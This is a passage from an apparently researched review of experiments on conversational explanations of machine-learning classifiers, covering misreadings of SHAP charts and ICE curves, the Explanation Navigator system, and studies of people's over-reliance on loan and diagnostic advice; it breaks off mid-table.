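The last column is calculated from the reported test statistics, assuming 21 people per group. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.55 and 0.64. On each set of eight questions, the chat group scored about a quarter of a question higher. The fixed-page group did slightly better on prediction error.

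Both groups made clearly better predictions than the model, but they identified its weak regions only about a third of the time. Kruschel and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on general knowledge or simple rules instead of understanding the model. For example, someone who knows that few people cycle in a gale can correct a forecast of high demand on a windy day without noticing that the model's forecasts are generally wrong in strong winds. So an accurate final decision is weak evidence that someone understands the model.

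The experiment had no group without assistance, so it can't show whether either form of help taught people anything beyond what they learned from the plots and the feedback. Participants made only modest use of the help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment. The plots may have left them little to ask about, because this type of model is designed to be readable. A model that is harder to read might leave more to explain in conversation. Kruschel and colleagues plan to include one in their full study, along with a group that gets no assistance.

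### How much can 42 people show?

Kruschel and colleagues say that, because the effect they observed was small, they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. But in such a small study, the observed effect is only a rough estimate of the true one. The smallest effect that a comparison of two equal groups will detect 80% of the time is approximately

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

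where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations and $n$ is the number of people per group. The factor 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 80% target. With 21 people per group, $d$ is 0.86, or nearly 0.9 after a correction for small samples.

That is larger than the effects in either study that found a benefit. If the chat assistant's true advantage over the fixed page were 0.5 standard deviations, about what Mindlin and colleagues found for their chat window, an experiment with 42 people would detect it only about 35% of the time. A non-significant result would be more likely than a significant one, even though the assistant worked.

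Model understanding scores were 3 percentage points higher with chat than with the fixed page, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points in favour of the fixed page to 15 points in favour of chat. The experiment makes a very large advantage for chat unlikely, but it does not rule out a useful one.

The remark would be right in practice if the true effect were close to the observed one. A study would need about 700 people per group to reliably detect an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, and most users would not notice a benefit that small. About 64 people per group would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.5 standard deviations.

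The results may differ because the alternative to conversation was better in some studies than in others. Readers in the Wizard-of-Oz study got no answers to their questions, and conversation had an advantage of about 0.6 standard deviations. Mindlin and colleagues' readers got every answer in one long report, and the advantage was about 0.5. Kruschel and colleagues' participants could look up answers on a prepared page, and the advantage was 0.15. Perhaps people mainly need the right answer when they are puzzled, and a well-written page often provides it. But the studies also used different models, tests and kinds of conversation, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish a trend. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to compare one chat system with several kinds of written help.

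### Other recent experiments

Few other experiments have tested people once they no longer had access to the conversation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports one in which people who had used the chatbot were right on 80.4% of the questions that could be answered from a feature-importance chart, compared with 67.6% for people who had only seen the explanation.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat system, a dashboard and no explanation. The 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI, checked alerts from a classifier that detects attacks on drones. The average score for understanding was 3.78 with chat and 3.68 with the dashboard. The researchers conclude that chat seemed more helpful but didn't lead to deeper comprehension. This may well be true, but they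 present the scores as subjective results, and such ratings can't establish whether chat deepened comprehension. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, the two groups rated their own understanding similarly even though one could predict the model better.

The experiments that removed the conversation tested people in the same session, so they measure only what people remember minutes later. An adviser might learn about a classifier during her training and not see a suspicious refusal until weeks later. Researchers would have to bring participants back on another day to find out whether she would still recognise it.

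## Can a conversation correct a misread explanation?

A person can read every bar of a SHAP chart correctly and still draw a false conclusion. Suppose the chart shows that the number of loans an applicant has held counted against her, and she infers that another loan would raise her score. The chart doesn't support that inference, because a SHAP value describes only the effect of her current number of loans.

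In an invented example, the score is highest for people who have held five loans and falls by 2 points for each loan more or fewer. The average applicant loses 2 points. An applicant with two loans and an applicant with eight each lose 6 points, so both get a SHAP value of −4 for this feature if the features don't interact. One more loan would raise the first applicant's score by 2 points and lower the second's by 2, so they need opposite advice even though their charts show the same bar.

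Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their result covers attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. In a model without interactions, each feature's score must also depend only on that feature's own part of the model.

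Reasonably flexible model classes, such as neural networks, include pairs of models that get the same explanation scores even though raising a feature increases one model's output and decreases the other's. Suppose a user guesses the direction from the scores, and for these scores her rule answers "increases" with probability $p$. She is right about the first model with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$, so her average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as if she tossed a coin.

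This is a worst case. For a linear model, someone who also knows a feature's average value can work out the direction from its score. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets, and they recommend running the model many times with different inputs, as a series of what-if queries does.

### What nine people read into three charts

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people before running the Explanation Navigator experiment. All nine had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. They looked at a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100, using six features such as the share of payments made on time. A score of 50 meant approval, and an applicant called Alex had scored 31.

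Nine participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time, and tried to answer the same four questions from each. The table shows how many participants relied on an unsupported assumption to answer.

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features mattered most? | Can answer | 7 | 9 |
| Did Alex's current value help or hurt? | Can answer | 4 | 6 |
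| Would raising this feature help? | 4 | 1 | Can answer |
| What would bring the score to 50? | 3 | Can answer | Can answer |

Participants generally read the displayed information correctly, but they rarely said that something was missing. One participant concluded from the negative bars in the SHAP chart that "their values were low and we need to increase them". One of the six features was the percentage of available credit already used. A negative bar for that feature probably comes from a high value, so increasing it would make things worse.

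With ICE curves, all nine ranked the features by the curves' size or shape. A steep curve shows that a feature could change the score a lot, but the feature may have contributed little to Alex's current score if Alex's value is close to average. All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

Some of these shortcuts can give the right answer. One participant decided that Alex's number of loans had helped him because it was at the peak of the curve. If the features don't interact, that is correct, since the peak can't be below the average. But the chart doesn't show whether they interact. The same problem affects one of the entries marked "Can answer". Participants worked out how Alex could reach 50 by adding up the effects of several ICE curves, which is also reliable only if the features don't interact.

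Xuan and colleagues call explanations like these leaky. The term comes from software, where a "leaky abstraction" is a simplification that works until someone needs the details it hides. A SHAP chart doesn't make clear that it compares Alex with an average applicant. Readers need that detail to work out what to change, though not to see which bar is longest. An explanation can therefore be leaky for one question and adequate for another, and drawing the same bars more clearly wouldn't solve the problem.

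An earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers also suggests that clarity isn't enough. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people in the United Kingdom to judge statements about four types of explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. When the answer could be inferred from the explanation, 85% were right about a map of how the prediction changes with two features, and 53% were right about a counterfactual. When it couldn't be inferred, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer it.

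The 2023 paper concludes that people over-interpret the explanations they find easiest to understand, but not all of its results fit. The model's structure was the hardest explanation to read, with 50% correct, yet people over-interpreted it more often than they did counterfactuals. More worrying, for two of the four types, people who over-interpreted the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits, so they would have little reason to ask a chatbot whether their inference was valid.

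### Showing people the right explanation

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed pairing explanations so that each supplies information the other leaves out. For example, a feature attribution might show that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show that a small reduction in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise mattered most, which the attribution would correct.

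The 2025 paper argues that a good pair should overlap a little, so that people can connect the two, but not so much that the second adds nothing. It expresses the new information in explanation $Y$, for someone who already has $X$, as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount the two share. The formula is more a way of organising the idea than something a developer can calculate, because the paper offers only rough indicators of $H$, such as the number of features shown. The paper also had no user study. It predicted that showing feature importance next to a counterfactual would prevent people from misreading the counterfactual.

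The later interviews give reason to doubt that prediction. In the second stage, participants saw all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions, but they tended to pick a favourite explanation and use it for everything. One person ranked the features from the ICE curves, noticed that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that ICE curves can rank features. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart and ignored it.

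In the third stage, participants used a chat assistant similar to the tool-calling systems described earlier. They chose one explanation to examine further and asked questions. The chat made the right explanation easier to find, but often didn't change how people understood the one they started with. A participant studying Alex's SHAP chart received a chart of global importance and found it "very confusing" that the two charts ranked features differently. Another read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones.

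Xuan and colleagues don't report how many misreadings the dashboard or the chat corrected, so the interviews show only that both can fail. The order of the stages also made correction difficult. Participants had explained their reasoning aloud twice before they reached the chat, and people may be reluctant to abandon a view they have just defended.

### Refuting the mistake before answering the question

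Research on teaching offers a reason why the right information may not be enough to correct a misreading. Teachers counter common misconceptions with refutation texts, which state the false belief, say that it is wrong, and give the correct account, usually with an explanation. One theory is that these texts work because the reader has both ideas in mind at once and can notice the conflict. Someone who reads only the correct account may never connect it with the old belief.

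*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 71 articles with 10,265 participants in total. Refutation texts consistently worked better than texts that gave the information without refuting a misconception. The advantage didn't detectably depend on the topic, the readers' education or the style of the text. The analysis left out interactive teaching, so it supports structuring an explanation as a refutation, but not using a chatbot to deliver it.

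Explanation Navigator, the system that Xuan and colleagues built after the interviews, applies this structure to explanations. The user starts with one explanation on the screen and types questions about it. If someone looking at Alex's SHAP chart asks whether paying on time more often would raise his score, the system takes four steps:

1. **Detect what the user wants to know.** A language model, GPT-5.1, identifies this as a question about the effect of a change.
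2. **Check it against the current explanation's scope.** The model compares the question with a written entry on SHAP charts, which covers what they are for, how the software makes them, and what they can't show.
3. **Say why the current explanation can't answer.** The reply explains that the chart compares Alex's present details with those of an average applicant, so it accounts for his score but doesn't predict what would happen if those details changed.
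4. **Show an explanation that can.** The reply includes an ICE curve for on-time payments and explains why this curve suits the question.

If the system can answer the question from the SHAP chart, it skips the last two steps. The original chart stays on the screen so the user can compare it with the new one.

With these entries, the language model doesn't have to infer the limits of each method, but the system's warnings depend on what its developers anticipated. The researchers included the misreadings they had seen in the interviews, and a different group of users might make different ones.

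The system can't observe a user's unstated inference, so it treats her question as a clue to it. This means it will sometimes correct a mistake she hasn't made. Someone who asks which feature mattered most while looking at an ICE curve may already know that the curve doesn't show this. But an unnecessary sentence about the explanation's scope does fairly little harm compared with leaving a false belief in place.

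Choosing the wrong tool is a bigger problem. In a random sample of 100 questions from the experiment, the language model chose the right tool 83 times. The researchers didn't separately report how often it missed a mismatch or wrongly detected one.

### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues recruited people online and assigned each to either a SHAP chart or ICE curves. Each explanation type had three groups of 51 to 54 people. One group saw the explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second could also chat with a version of the system that stopped after step 3, called scope disclosure. The third used the full system.

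Everyone studied the explanation for two sample applicants, and the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each. The researchers then removed the chat and tested everyone with five questions on each of two new applicants. The questions covered the four topics from the interviews and whether a finding about one applicant held for others. Every question had the option "Cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten.

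| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| SHAP: questions the chart can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP: questions outside its scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE: all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE: questions outside its scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People without a chat did very badly on questions outside the explanation's scope. For ICE curves, they chose "Cannot tell" only 16.4% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so they were drawn towards the wrong answers. Scope disclosure roughly doubled that figure, and the full system added a further 26.3 percentage points (16.0 for SHAP charts). All these differences were statistically significant. People who had used the full system minutes earlier still got more than a third of the out-of-scope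 questions wrong.

Two of the overall SHAP scores don't match the scores they combine. With four questions inside the scope and six outside, the baseline should be 44.3% instead of 49.3%, and the full system should be 71.6% instead of 76.0%. The gain is about 27 points either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

People seem to have found it somewhat unsatisfying to be told only what an explanation can't do. Those who used scope disclosure rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than did those who saw only the chart, although it was the same kind of chart. Users of the full system didn't see the chart as less detailed, and they found their chatbot more useful.

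### Did people just learn to tick "Cannot tell"?

A participant who ticked "Cannot tell" every time would score 60%, nearly as much as the SHAP group with scope disclosure and more than the ICE group. So the overall scores alone don't show that anyone understood the explanations better.

People learned to treat questions the explanation could answer differently from out-of-scope questions, which it could not. For SHAP charts, the full system cut the error rate on out-of-scope questions from 71.3% to 34.3%, or by about half. If people had achieved this by switching half of all their answers to "Cannot tell", their accuracy on the answerable questions would have fallen from 67.6% to about 33%. Instead it rose to 80.4%. For ICE curves, accuracy on the answerable questions rose by 13.4 points.

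Scope disclosure alone may have made some people too cautious about ICE curves. Accuracy on answerable questions, calculated from the overall and out-of-scope scores, was about 76% without a chat and 72% with scope disclosure. The drop is small, and the calculation may be unreliable because the SHAP figures are inconsistent.

People might also have learned which types of question to refuse without understanding why. The researchers built the system to correct the misreadings from the interviews, and the test mostly asked about those same misreadings. The chat instructions even suggested asking whether a better payment rate would increase the applicant's score, which is close to a test question. Knowing that a SHAP chart can't answer this is useful however someone learned it, but a test with new kinds of question would show whether people can work out an explanation's limits for themselves.

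### Was the correction necessary?

No group in the experiment used an ordinary chat, which supplies the right explanation without commenting on the first. Xuan and colleagues left it out because their interviews had shown that such a chat didn't reliably correct people. Nine interviews are weak support for that decision, especially as the interviewees had already committed to their answers. The online participants hadn't, so an ordinary chat might have helped them more.

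The difference between the scope disclosure and full-system groups is good evidence that adding a second explanation helps, because both groups had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time. The evidence for scope disclosure itself is weaker, because some of the improvement may have come from extra time and different instructions. The group without a chat finished in 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 for the scope disclosure group. Only the chat groups were told that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and only they got suggested questions about its limits.

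The instructions also make the chat logs hard to interpret. The researchers report that 77.5% of the questions were outside the explanation's scope, and take this as a sign that people often want information an explanation can't provide. But participants had to ask at least 10 questions and asked about 12 each, and the suggestions steered them towards the explanation's limits.

The 2025 paper also lacks a comparison with a printed warning. Its test covered only three kinds of out-of-scope question for each explanation, so three sentences under the chart could have dealt with all of them. In general, though, the paper is right that nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out and that a long list would overwhelm people. Kruschel and colleagues found no clear advantage for a chat assistant over a good page of prepared answers, so a developer should try the three sentences before building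 a chatbot.

### Correcting a belief that someone already holds

The experiment also didn't test people before the chat. It shows that people who had used the system misread explanations less often, but some of them may never have formed the false belief. Researchers would have to record a misreading before the conversation to show that the conversation corrected it.

In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) tested whether a conversation could correct misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Each of their 375 participants rated 16 such statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One group then talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the statement each person believed most strongly, and Claude argued against their reasons for believing it. A second group read a textbook-style passage about their statement,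 and a third chatted about something unrelated. The table shows each group's average belief in those statements, counting only people who completed every stage.

| | Before | Right after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the belief | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The dialogue clearly worked, and most of its effect lasted for two months. Its advantage over the passage was about 10 points right after the session and 9 points two months later, so there is little sign that it shrank. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the advantage faded, because the later difference was no longer statistically significant. The study also doesn't show that conversation is better than a written refutation. The passages addressed the misconceptions only indirectly, while the AI openly argued against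 them, so the explicit refutation may account for the difference.

Beliefs about the other 15 statements hardly changed, and the dialogue had no significant advantage on these. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) similarly found that talking to an AI system weakened false beliefs but did not build a lasting ability to recognise other false claims.

If corrections of misread explanations are equally narrow, step 4 of Explanation Navigator risks leading users to misread a second explanation. A user who asks what would raise Alex's score learns that the SHAP chart can't show this and receives an ICE curve instead. All nine interviewees wrongly inferred from ICE curves which features mattered most. The experiment tested people only on the type of explanation they started with, so it can't show whether they misread the second one.

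## Do conversational explanations make people rely on the classifier too much?

A bank adviser who understands an explanation still has to decide whether to believe the classifier. She over-relies on it if she follows its advice when it is wrong, and under-relies on it if she rejects its advice when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, treats reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

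The most direct evidence comes from the loan study by He and colleagues. They found that every kind of explanation made people give up more of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, and that a GPT-4 chat did this more than a dashboard.

### Ten loans, five interfaces

Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications twice. They first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy and named the three features that had influenced them most. They then saw the classifier's advice and could change their answer. He and colleagues chose the ten applications so that the advice was right for seven and wrong for three. In a pilot, 20 people without advice got about 60% right, so the classifier was somewhat more accurate than they were, but far from reliable.

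Everyone received the advice, and five groups of 61 or 62 people differed in what came with it:

- no explanation
- a dashboard with five explanation tools
- a rule-based chat, where users picked questions from menus and got the output of the same tools
- a version of that chat that challenged the user's criteria, by comparing the three features the user had named with those the classifier relied on
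- a chat in which users could type anything, and GPT-4 picked the tool and put its output into words

### Measuring reliance in both directions

He et al. used two measures that count only the loans where the classifier's advice contradicted the person's first answer. Suppose the adviser takes part and gets six of the ten loans right on her own.

| Advice | Her first answer | Loans | What she does after seeing the advice |
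|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | Keeps all four answers |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Switches on two, keeps one wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | Keeps one correct answer, gives up the other |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her wrong answer |

The first measure, relative positive AI reliance, is how often she switches to correct advice after an initial error. She did so in two of three chances, so she scores 0.67. The second, relative positive self-reliance, is how often she keeps a correct answer against wrong advice. She did so in one of two chances, so she scores 0.5. A perfect user would score 1 on both, while someone who always accepts the advice would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

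| Group | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Final decisions correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min |
| Rule-based chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat that challenges the user's criteria | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min |

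The second measure dropped most, from 0.57 to 0.29, with the dashboard, which involves no conversation. The two rule-based chats scored about the same as the dashboard. The difference for the ordinary rule-based chat is 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.21, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations. The GPT-4 chat did significantly worse than the dashboard, with a difference of 0.18 and an interval from about 0.05 to 0.31.

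The study gives good evidence that explanations increased over-reliance and some evidence that a fluent chat increased it further, but no evidence that conversation alone had this effect.

On the first measure, only the group using the ordinary rule-based chat differed significantly from the group with no explanation. The overall test (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurate their decisions were, although the GPT-4 group spent almost twice as long as the dashboard group.

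The second measure is imprecise because each person saw only three wrong recommendations, and only those that contradicted a correct first answer counted. A single decision could therefore move someone's score from 0 to 1. People with no such case have no score, so the group average depends on how researchers treat them.

### Where the extra reliance went

It may seem odd that people could become so much worse at resisting wrong advice without making worse decisions overall. The reported averages are enough to work out why. Let $a$ be the share of correct advice that people followed in their final decisions and $b$ the share of wrong advice they followed. With seven correct recommendations and three wrong ones, overall agreement with the classifier $A$ and accuracy $C$ are

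$$A = 0.7a + 0.3b, \qquad C = 0.7a + 0.3(1-b).$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives these figures, where rounding could shift the right-hand column by up to two points:

| Group | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Rule-based chat | 90% | 87% |
| Chat that challenges the user's criteria | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% |

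Even without explanations, people hardly distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. People who used the GPT-4 chat followed wrong advice slightly more often than correct advice. Compared with people who had no explanation, they gained about 0.8 correct decisions out of ten by following more correct advice, but lost about 0.7 by following more wrong advice.

If people's habits stayed the same, the GPT-4 group's extra reliance would lead to more correct decisions overall whenever the classifier's advice was right more than about two-thirds of the time. The advice in this study was right 70% of the time, which is close to that threshold. The same habits would produce about 8 more correct decisions per hundred if the advice were right 90% of the time, and about 6 fewer if it were right half the time.

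Accepting all the classifier's advice would have made 70% of decisions correct, more than any group averaged. By that standard, people relied on the classifier too little. But a bank that keeps an adviser in the process presumably wants her to catch the classifier's mistakes, and people who used the GPT-4 chat accepted more than nine in ten of them.

### What the study found about understanding

He and colleagues found no significant difference in self-rated understanding between the dashboard and the two rule-based chats, and concluded that their hypothesis about understanding had no support. They also found no significant difference in trust between the dashboard and the chats. Their abstract still says that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding of the system and higher trust than the dashboard, but this reflects small differences that could easily be due to chance.

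The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse than the dashboard group and both rule-based chat groups on "objective feature understanding", the one objective measure. It compares the three features that a participant named as reasons for a decision with the SHAP ranking for that applicant. This is an imperfect measure of understanding, because a participant could know what the classifier relies on and deliberately use other criteria. Still, the GPT-4 group's decisions agreed with the classifier as often as those of any other group, while their reasons matched the classifier's less well. One would expect this if some of them accepted the label without taking in the explanation.

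Kruschel and colleagues later cited the study for benefits it didn't find. They use it as evidence that conversational help reduces the time people need to find information, although its chat users took longer than its dashboard users. They also list it, along with two other studies, as showing faster answers and higher objective understanding and trust. They report its warning about over-reliance correctly.

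### Is it an illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues think the cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the classic research by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants felt they knew how a bicycle or a zip worked until they had to explain it in detail, and then their confidence dropped sharply. In the loan study, a fluent account of a prediction might have given people the same false sense that they understood the classifier, so that they saw no reason to question it.

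He and colleagues infer the illusion from people's behaviour and from correlations, but they don't test this account. For example, people who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the features were less likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice (a correlation of −0.29). A test would ask people to rate their understanding, explain or predict what the classifier does with new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating would be evidence of the illusion.

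Several of the results fit the account poorly:

- People with a higher general tendency to trust automated systems gave higher ratings of their own understanding and also kept fewer correct answers. Trust could therefore have produced both, without any illusion.
- Objective feature understanding had almost the same negative correlation with keeping correct answers (−0.30). If a false sense of understanding were the problem, people whose reasons really matched the classifier's should have done better.
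- GPT-4 users reported slightly less trust than dashboard users, though not significantly. An interface that created a stronger illusion should have had the opposite effect.
- When the advice contradicted their first answer, people in all four explanation groups switched about 57% of the time. The GPT-4 chat didn't make people more willing to change their minds in general, as a more persuasive interface presumably would. It seems to have led them to do so in the wrong cases.

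The illusion may well be real. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports an experiment with a system that judges whether sentences are positive or negative. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimates for individual words, participants became worse at predicting its output but rated it as no less predictable. Here too, the illusion is the researchers' hypothesis to explain the result. They suggest that people's own opinions about the sentences made them feel they understood the system. Loan applications could have a similar effect, because most people have views about who deserves a loan.

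The GPT-4 group's low score may have more ordinary explanations. He and colleagues expected the study to take 30 minutes and paid a fixed £4, plus 5 pence for each correct decision. People who spent an hour on it may have got tired and started to accept whatever the classifier advised.

The GPT-4 group also used a different mix of explanations. Each participant used partial dependence plots, which show how a feature affects predictions in general, an average of 3.6 times, compared with 13.5 times in the ordinary rule-based chat. The GPT-4 group used SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if queries more.

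They could also ask for an opinion, which no menu offered. Their 1,946 messages included questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If GPT-4 had only repeated the label in the classifier's output, the user would seem to have two advisers who agreed. Someone who mistakes the chat model for the classifier, as one of Barbu and colleagues' participants did, wouldn't know that there were two models.

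### How much weight the GPT-4 result can bear

He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, after registering their plan for the other four. They recruited its participants separately, so people weren't randomly assigned between GPT-4 and the dashboard as they were among the original groups. People who signed up later could have differed in ways that the researchers didn't measure. The gap between GPT-4 and the dashboard is wide enough to take seriously, but someone should repeat the experiment with all the groups recruited together.

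GPT-4 also dates from 2023. A current model might choose explanations better and warn users when a prediction looks doubtful, or it might just be more convincing. The study can't show which effect would be stronger. The results come from one task with ten applications, and the participants were lay people recruited online who had no responsibility for the loans. A loan officer would know more about repayment and have more to lose from a mistake.

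### Reliance in newer experiments

In most experiments published in 2026, explanations in fluent prose increased reliance, but these experiments tested single texts rather than conversations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict from a table whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o gave every participant a prediction and gave three-quarters of them an explanation too, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the predictions significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none. Their accuracy didn't change, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

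The extremely persuasive texts increased reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. This suggests that developers can't prevent over-reliance just by telling a language model to avoid persuasive language. GPT-4o both made and explained the predictions in this experiment, so the texts didn't come from an explanation tool.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not significant. The researchers caution that these results don't show that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

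*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit in an experiment using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With a language model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the prediction. They also recovered from 47.5% of wrong predictions, compared with 27.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

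The difference is probably that readers can check an explanation more easily for an LSAT question than for a loan prediction. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can spot a bad inference by comparing each step of the explanation with the text. An explanation of a loan prediction shows why the classifier gave its label, not whether the applicant will repay, so it can be entirely faithful to the classifier even when the classifier is wrong. The adviser can catch the error only if she has information the classifier lacks, for instance that a missing credit history is a clerical mistake. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research that fits this account. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

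How much people say they rely on a system may not match what they do. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a language-model chat or a dashboard to answer questions about manufacturing data. The chat reduced people's reported mental effort, but neither interface was consistently more accurate, and people didn't prefer the chat as the only basis for later decisions. The study can't show whether chat makes people rely too much on a classifier, because it measured their stated willingness to rely on the system and had no classifier whose wrong advice they could accept or reject.

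### Telling people how often the classifier is wrong

An easy remedy is to state the classifier's error rate, and the wording seems to matter. Vicente and Matute tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). Their participants sorted images of tissue samples for a fictitious disease, first with advice from an AI system and then alone. The system made systematic errors, always missing the disease in some samples or always finding it where it was absent.

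In the first experiment, some participants were told that the advice was 20% wrong and others that it was 80% correct. Those told about the errors followed less of the wrong advice and were less likely to repeat the system's bias when they later worked without it. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias, with no percentage, also made participants less likely to repeat the bias later.

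In the third experiment, people who got the advice with a warning still made more errors than people who worked without advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies that found stating a system's accuracy could even increase reliance. A bank would probably do better to tell its adviser that three in ten recommendations are wrong than that seven in ten are right.

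An overall error rate doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, though. The classifier's confidence in each case might help, but in the loan study it would have flagged only one of the three errors, because He and colleagues had deliberately included two wrong predictions in which the classifier was highly confident.

### Making people decide first

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's habit of accepting advice, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such measures can reduce over-reliance. Once the adviser has formed her own view of an application, she should be able to treat the classifier's advice as a second opinion.

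All participants in the loan study made a decision before seeing the advice. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, people in the GPT-4 group usually gave that answer up. Deciding first is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance, but it may still reduce it, since the study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

A more direct test, published in November 2026, gave evidence against the remedy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 48 physicians and final-year medical students to judge heart sounds either before or after seeing an AI system's advice. They told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in tests. Over four blocks of ten recordings, its actual accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and then zero.

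Participants' accuracy with the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some participants made a diagnosis before seeing the advice. These initial diagnoses did not get significantly worse, so participants in this group were giving up correct answers after seeing the advice. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned noticing that the system had become less reliable.

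Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system, since their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the advice. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so its result may not generalize well to ordinary errors. *AI Watchdog* also describes a study of psychiatric decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures likewise did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations.

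*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing measures that reduced over-reliance most in earlier research were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. This is a particular problem for conversational systems, whose main attraction is that they are easy to use.

### Giving evidence for and against

A system could present the evidence for and against the classifier's answer and leave the judgement to the user, instead of defending the answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) calls this approach evaluative AI and groups it with cognitive forcing, because both encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves.

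In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested two-sided explanations on hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, were correct.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
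|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
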